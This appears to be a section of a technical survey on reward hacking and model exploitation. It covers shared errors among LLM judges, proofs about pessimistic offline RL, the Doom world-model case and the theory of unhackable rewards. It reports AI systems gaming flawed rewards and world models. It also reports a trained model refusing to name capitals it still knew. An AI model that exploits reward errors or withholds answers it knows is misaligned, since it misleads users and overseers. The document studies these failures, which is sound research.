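The rubric can also cause an error that all the judges share. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. More judges with the same rubric would not have fixed this.

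### A shared doubt about former states

Judges can also share an error that lowers rewards. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for an answer it rejected, and 0.5 for abstaining. They made the judges strict to teach the models to abstain.

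The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98 percent of the 187 other former capitals it could name before. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", it answered 94 percent of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals. In a separate test, changing only the 12 verdicts from acceptance to rejection raised the refusal rate from 5 to 90 percent.

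A majority vote of five judges did not help. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two language models trained on it refused to name 85 and 95 percent of the capitals they had known. Ensemble pessimism would probably have been worse, because taking the minimum rejects an answer whenever any one judge does.

The experiment also suggests which errors spread to new questions. When a judge wrongly rewarded a particular answer, the model mostly memorized it for that question, and only about 9 percent of the effect carried over to new ones. Rewarding long answers, by contrast, made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. The optimizer can exploit an error tied to length, format or a kind of question on every new prompt, and these errors are also the easiest for a reader to notice.

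### How far the comparison with control goes

In most of these experiments, the language model's whole response is a single decision that receives one score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this setting as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which each choice is scored separately. This setting has no Bellman updates to spread an overestimate to earlier steps, and no short rollouts to create edge-of-reach states. Overoptimization here comes from the reward model's errors alone, whereas a failure on Walker2d can have several causes.

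Reward model ensembles begin with less diversity than control ensembles because their members usually start from one pretrained network, while members of a control ensemble usually start from separate random weights. This makes shared errors more likely among reward models, so how often they occur there is weak evidence of how often they occur in HalfCheetah. The reward model ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds are the closest match to control ensembles, and they still rewarded length and lists.

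The lack of ground truth is the hardest difference to account for. MuJoCo can compute the next state exactly, but there is no way to compute the true quality of a summary, and human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. Researchers substitute a larger reward model or another judge, which can bias the results in either direction. If the substitute shares an error with the ensemble, that error won't show up in the measurement. Afrin and Shihab prove that the substitute's own random errors look exactly like an error shared by every ensemble member.

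## What can be proved about optimizing against an imperfect model

A proof about optimization has to assume a limit on how far predictions can be from true quality, but it doesn't have to measure true quality. If the assumption is strong enough, pessimism works. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) works out what an offline agent's penalty has to satisfy.

### A penalty that covers every error at once

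Their tasks last H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm works backward from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty has to meet one condition. With probability at least 1 − ξ,

|estimated update − exact update| ≤ Γ(s, a) at every state, action and step at once

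where the exact update uses the real dynamics and the algorithm's own value for the next state. When this holds, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

2 · (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path)

MOPO's theorem has the same form. The proof splits the shortfall into how much the algorithm overestimates along the learned policy's path and how much it underestimates along the best policy's path. The penalty removes the first part because no penalized estimate is too high. It increases the second part by a known amount. An estimate can be too low by up to Γ because of the error and by another Γ because of the penalty.

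Overestimation is the dangerous part because the same data determine both the model's errors and the policy, so the policy tends to favour actions that the errors make look better than they are. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*. If someone chose the policy without looking at the data, and the errors averaged zero, the overestimation would average zero too.

### Right for each action, right for all of them

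A simple example is a single choice among actions that the dataset covers unevenly. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the data contain 100 tries of it. Another 100 actions are worth 0, with one try each. Every try has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average for the good action is accurate to about 0.1, but the highest of the other 100 estimates is about 2.5 on average. The table shows the results for different penalties, where n is the number of tries.

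| Penalty | Chance of covering one given error | Chance of covering all 101 errors | Chance of choosing a worthless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | nearly 100% |
| 1.96/√n | 95% | 0.6% | about 25% |
| 3.5/√n | 99.95% | 95% | about 0.2% |

The penalty in the middle row is large enough for any given action 95 percent of the time, but the agent still chooses a worthless action in about a quarter of cases. Testing the penalty on randomly drawn actions would give the 95 percent figure and would not show how often the agent chooses a worthless action.

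More searching widens this gap. Suppose a penalty is too small for 1 percent of candidate plans. A planner that compares 500 independent candidates, as many as PETS drew in one round on HalfCheetah, meets at least one of these failures with probability

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3 percent

Treating the candidates as independent is a simplification, because similar plans tend to share their errors and 500 real candidates therefore behave like fewer than 500 independent ones. But a planner that concentrates its search around the best plan so far can find a cluster of failures once it has found one. A failure does harm only if it raises the predicted reward enough for the planner to choose that plan. In the middle row, at least one penalty is too small more than 99 percent of the time, but the agent makes a bad choice only about 25 percent of the time.

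A surprisingly small penalty can cover all the errors at once when they are independent noise of known size. For a million actions, about 5.5/√n would be enough. Using a larger multiplier doesn't help in the same way when the predictors share an error, because the disagreement between them, which it multiplies, may be close to zero.

### Where the condition holds

Jin and colleagues prove that their condition holds when the environment is linear. Each state and action has a list φ of d known features, and the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear in those features. The penalty is then

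Γ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ adds up φφᵀ over the recorded steps, plus the identity matrix. If the environment is a small table of states and actions, this becomes β/√(n + 1), where n counts how often the data contain that pair at that step. The multiplier β is proportional to d · H, apart from a logarithmic factor. When the data cover the best policy's path well, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes, so halving it takes four times as much data.

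Poor coverage elsewhere does not affect the bound, so the agent can do much better than the policy that collected the data. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of about β. Part of that factor can be avoided by dividing the data so that each step of the algorithm uses a separate portion. This replaces d with √d in β but leaves less data for each step. When the states and actions fit in a small table, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a tighter penalty that uses the estimated variance of the reward and the next state's value instead of the largest possible variance.

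The linear penalty does not depend on the recorded rewards. Neither does disagreement among infinitely wide networks, which is why that disagreement can miss an error that all the networks share. This does no harm in the linear case, because the true function is assumed to be linear. The model therefore cannot extrapolate with the wrong shape, and the only uncertainty is how precisely the data determine the slope.

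Jin and colleagues extend the result to kernels, which can describe curved functions. Their guarantee assumes a limit on how complicated the exact updates can be, as measured by the kernel, and β has to grow with that limit. A measure of spread that ignores the rewards can therefore still bound the error, but only if we know how complicated the true values are. The dataset does not provide this limit, which could be very large for a robot whose value drops sharply between a stable posture and a fall. MOPO, MOReL and SAC-N use ensembles of neural networks with no such limit and no proof that their penalties meet the condition.

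### What counts as model exploitation

Proving a negative result requires a definition of the failure, and the term "model exploitation" took some time to settle. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the related terms "model bias" and "compounding error" to at least the early 2010s. Their roots are in control theory, where a 1996 paper used "exploit" in a similar way. In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues wrote that their policies often exploited regions with little training data.

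In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber describe the best-known early case. They trained a network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained an agent entirely in the network's simulation of that level. In some rollouts, the agent moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made a fireball fade as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still uses the case as an example of an agent exploiting errors in its model.

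Ha and Schmidhuber addressed the problem by raising the model's temperature, which makes it more random. The score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. A random policy averages 210 in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the temperature in the first row, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn from. Almost any policy would have scored close to 2,100 without searching for an error, so this row is not the most extreme case of exploitation, although it looks like it.

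The set phrase caught on after this paper and the one that introduced MBPO. In the MBPO paper, Janner and colleagues looked for model exploitation and found little of it, which they attribute to short rollouts. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its returns in the real environment, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns.

Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the usual formal version, in which exploitation means that the model overestimates a policy's return, by at most some amount C. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the order of policies instead. Two dynamics models are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

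return of π > return of π′ in one model, and return of π′ > return of π in the other

In practice, one of the two models is the real environment. The two definitions can disagree. A model that adds 10 to every return overestimates all of them but still ranks the policies correctly. Suppose instead that walking earns 50 and running earns 40 in the real environment, while the model predicts 30 and 35. The model underestimates both, yet an optimizer that uses it will choose running, which earns 10 less than walking. Only the order of the predicted returns matters for choosing a policy, but a user deciding whether a robot is safe enough to deploy also cares about their level.

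### Why some pair is always in the wrong order

The main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, where a policy is a list of probabilities. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all policies sufficiently close to it. Every such set contains a pair of policies that the two models rank in opposite order, unless one model is *trivial* or the two models are *equivalent*. A trivial model gives every policy the same return, as the Doom model nearly did at low temperature. Equivalent models rank all policies alike.

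The result also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, however small, so keeping only good policies does not avoid the problem. It holds for policies that are almost deterministic as well.

At any policy, each of the two models has a gradient, the direction of change in the policy's probabilities that raises the return under that model fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some other direction raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other. Small steps in that direction and in the opposite one give two policies that the models rank in opposite order.

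Suppose that a policy has two adjustable probabilities, and the gradient of the return is (1, 0) in the real environment and (0.8, 0.6) in the model. The two gradients are only 37 degrees apart, but a small step in the direction (−0.5, 1) lowers the real return at a rate of 0.5 and raises the model's return at a rate of 0.2.

To avoid such a pair, the gradients must point the same way at every policy in the open set where neither is zero. A policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines it everywhere. So if the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, they do so for all policies, and the models must be equivalent. A learned model with even a slight error will almost never be exactly equivalent to the real environment.

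The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the two differ much in real return. In the example, an optimizer that follows the model's gradient moves along (0.8, 0.6), which raises the real return at a rate of 0.8. It starts to lower the real return only where the model's gradient and the real gradient are more than 90 degrees apart, as they presumably were when Kurutach and colleagues saw predicted returns rise on Swimmer while real returns fell.

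The theorem is also consistent with the guarantee for pessimism. Its general form covers any two ways of computing returns, including one that subtracts a penalty, so a pessimistic model also misranks some policies. Jin and colleagues' result limits how much return can be lost because of this.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover most of the systems in the experiments. HalfCheetah has continuous states and actions, and a policy network with fewer weights than there are free probabilities can't represent every nearby policy. The problem can still occur in these systems, because the small step forward and back works for any parameterized policy for which the gradients point in different directions.

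### The relation to reward hacking

The definition adapts one for rewards from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a substitute reward *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper shows that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only in trivial cases, such as a constant reward. Its proof relies on the return being linear in the reward. The return is not linear in the dynamics, because an error in one transition also affects which states come later, so the theorem for dynamics models needed a new proof. That proof yields the result for rewards as a special case.

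Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that policy π′ has a higher return than π. We can keep the real dynamics and define a new reward for each state and action, proportional to how much more often π′ visits it than π does. Policy π′ then has a higher return than π under the new reward, even though its true return is lower.

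An error in the dynamics cannot always reproduce the effect of an error in the reward. For example, if the true reward depends only on the action, with 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, a wrong reward can make pressing right look better, but no error in the dynamics can, because a policy that always presses left has the same return under every dynamics model.

The two problems also seem to differ when an agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has a substitute reward that is unhackable on the list and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to that proof and shows that dynamics models have no matching guarantee. The paper concludes that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", but its counterexample is more reassuring. The counterexample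 has no interesting unexploitable pair because every possible dynamics model ranks its three policies correctly. It is still an open question when a finite list is safe.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that unhackability is too strict a standard, since only a rescaled version of the true reward can meet it on a large set of policies. The objection applies equally to dynamics models, because a definition that nearly every learned model fails cannot be used to distinguish good models from bad ones.

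### A safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance, ε. Two models are *ε-exploitable* only if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order and the gap in value between the two policies is more than ε for both models. Whether this can happen depends on the effective horizon and on the model's largest error, δ, the maximum total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions at any state and action.

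The calculation starts from a bound by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. With rewards between 0 and 1, the older bound on the error in a policy's return was γδ/(1−γ)². It treats the model as misplacing another δ of the probability at every step, forever. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 990, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)^t, which shrinks toward zero but never passes it. Adding up the steps gives

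largest error in a return = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)·δ), with h = 1/(1−γ)

No smaller bound is possible, because the error reaches this size when a rewarding state lasts forever in one model but transitions to a worthless state with probability δ at each step in the other.

For two models to misrank a pair by more than ε each, their returns must differ by more than ε for at least one of the policies. If the largest error is no more than ε, this cannot happen. A simple sufficient condition is

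1/(1−γ) < √(ε/δ)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the square root is 100, so effective horizons below 100 are safe. The exact formula gives a limit of 101, which just includes γ = 0.99. The next table applies the exact formulas to less accurate models.

| Largest model error, δ | Longest safe effective horizon for ε = 1 | Largest error in a return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 9.0 |
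| 0.01 | 11 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 90.8 |

At γ = 0.99, a model that misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability can produce a return estimate that is off by half of the maximum return.

The safe horizon is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. A pair counts only if both preferences exceed ε, so a policy that is much worse in reality can still score slightly higher in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the model's largest error in a policy's return. With ε = 1, the optimizer could therefore lose almost 2 units of return within the safe horizon.

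These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. The largest error limits the loss but predicts its size poorly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes three-state examples with γ = 0.9, in which the policies differ only in how often they choose one of two actions. A pair of models with δ = 0.81 misranked policies by at most 0.66, while a pair with δ = 0.64 misranked them by up to 4.35.

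### What an ensemble does not supply

Using the safe horizon requires knowing δ. Ensemble disagreement does not provide it, because the members can share an error. Because δ is the maximum over all states and actions, including those not in the data, a single badly predicted transition can set its value even if the policy never goes there.

Averages are easier to measure, but they give weak guarantees. For complete rollouts, the bound by Janner and colleagues, with ε_m for the model's average error on recorded data and ε_π for the change in policy, is

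overestimate ≤ 2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π/(1−γ)

Suppose r_max = 1, γ = 0.99, the model is perfect on the recorded data, and the policy has changed by only 0.01. The bound still allows an overestimate of 400, which is twice the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns.

The trusted region of Frauenknecht and colleagues is a compromise, since only the largest model error inside it matters. But using it still requires knowing that error, and they accept ensemble disagreement as a proxy for it only on the assumption that the model has enough capacity to represent the environment.

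The safe horizon also does not determine how long rollouts should be. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 even if its rollouts last five steps and a Q-function estimates the return after that. The theorem compares returns over complete runs in each model, without a Q-function, so it doesn't contradict the case for long rollouts. Meeting the theorem's condition with an inaccurate model means lowering γ, which changes the task. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for a crash 100 steps ahead is discounted to less than 0.003 percent of its full value, so the agent would have almost no reason to avoid the crash.
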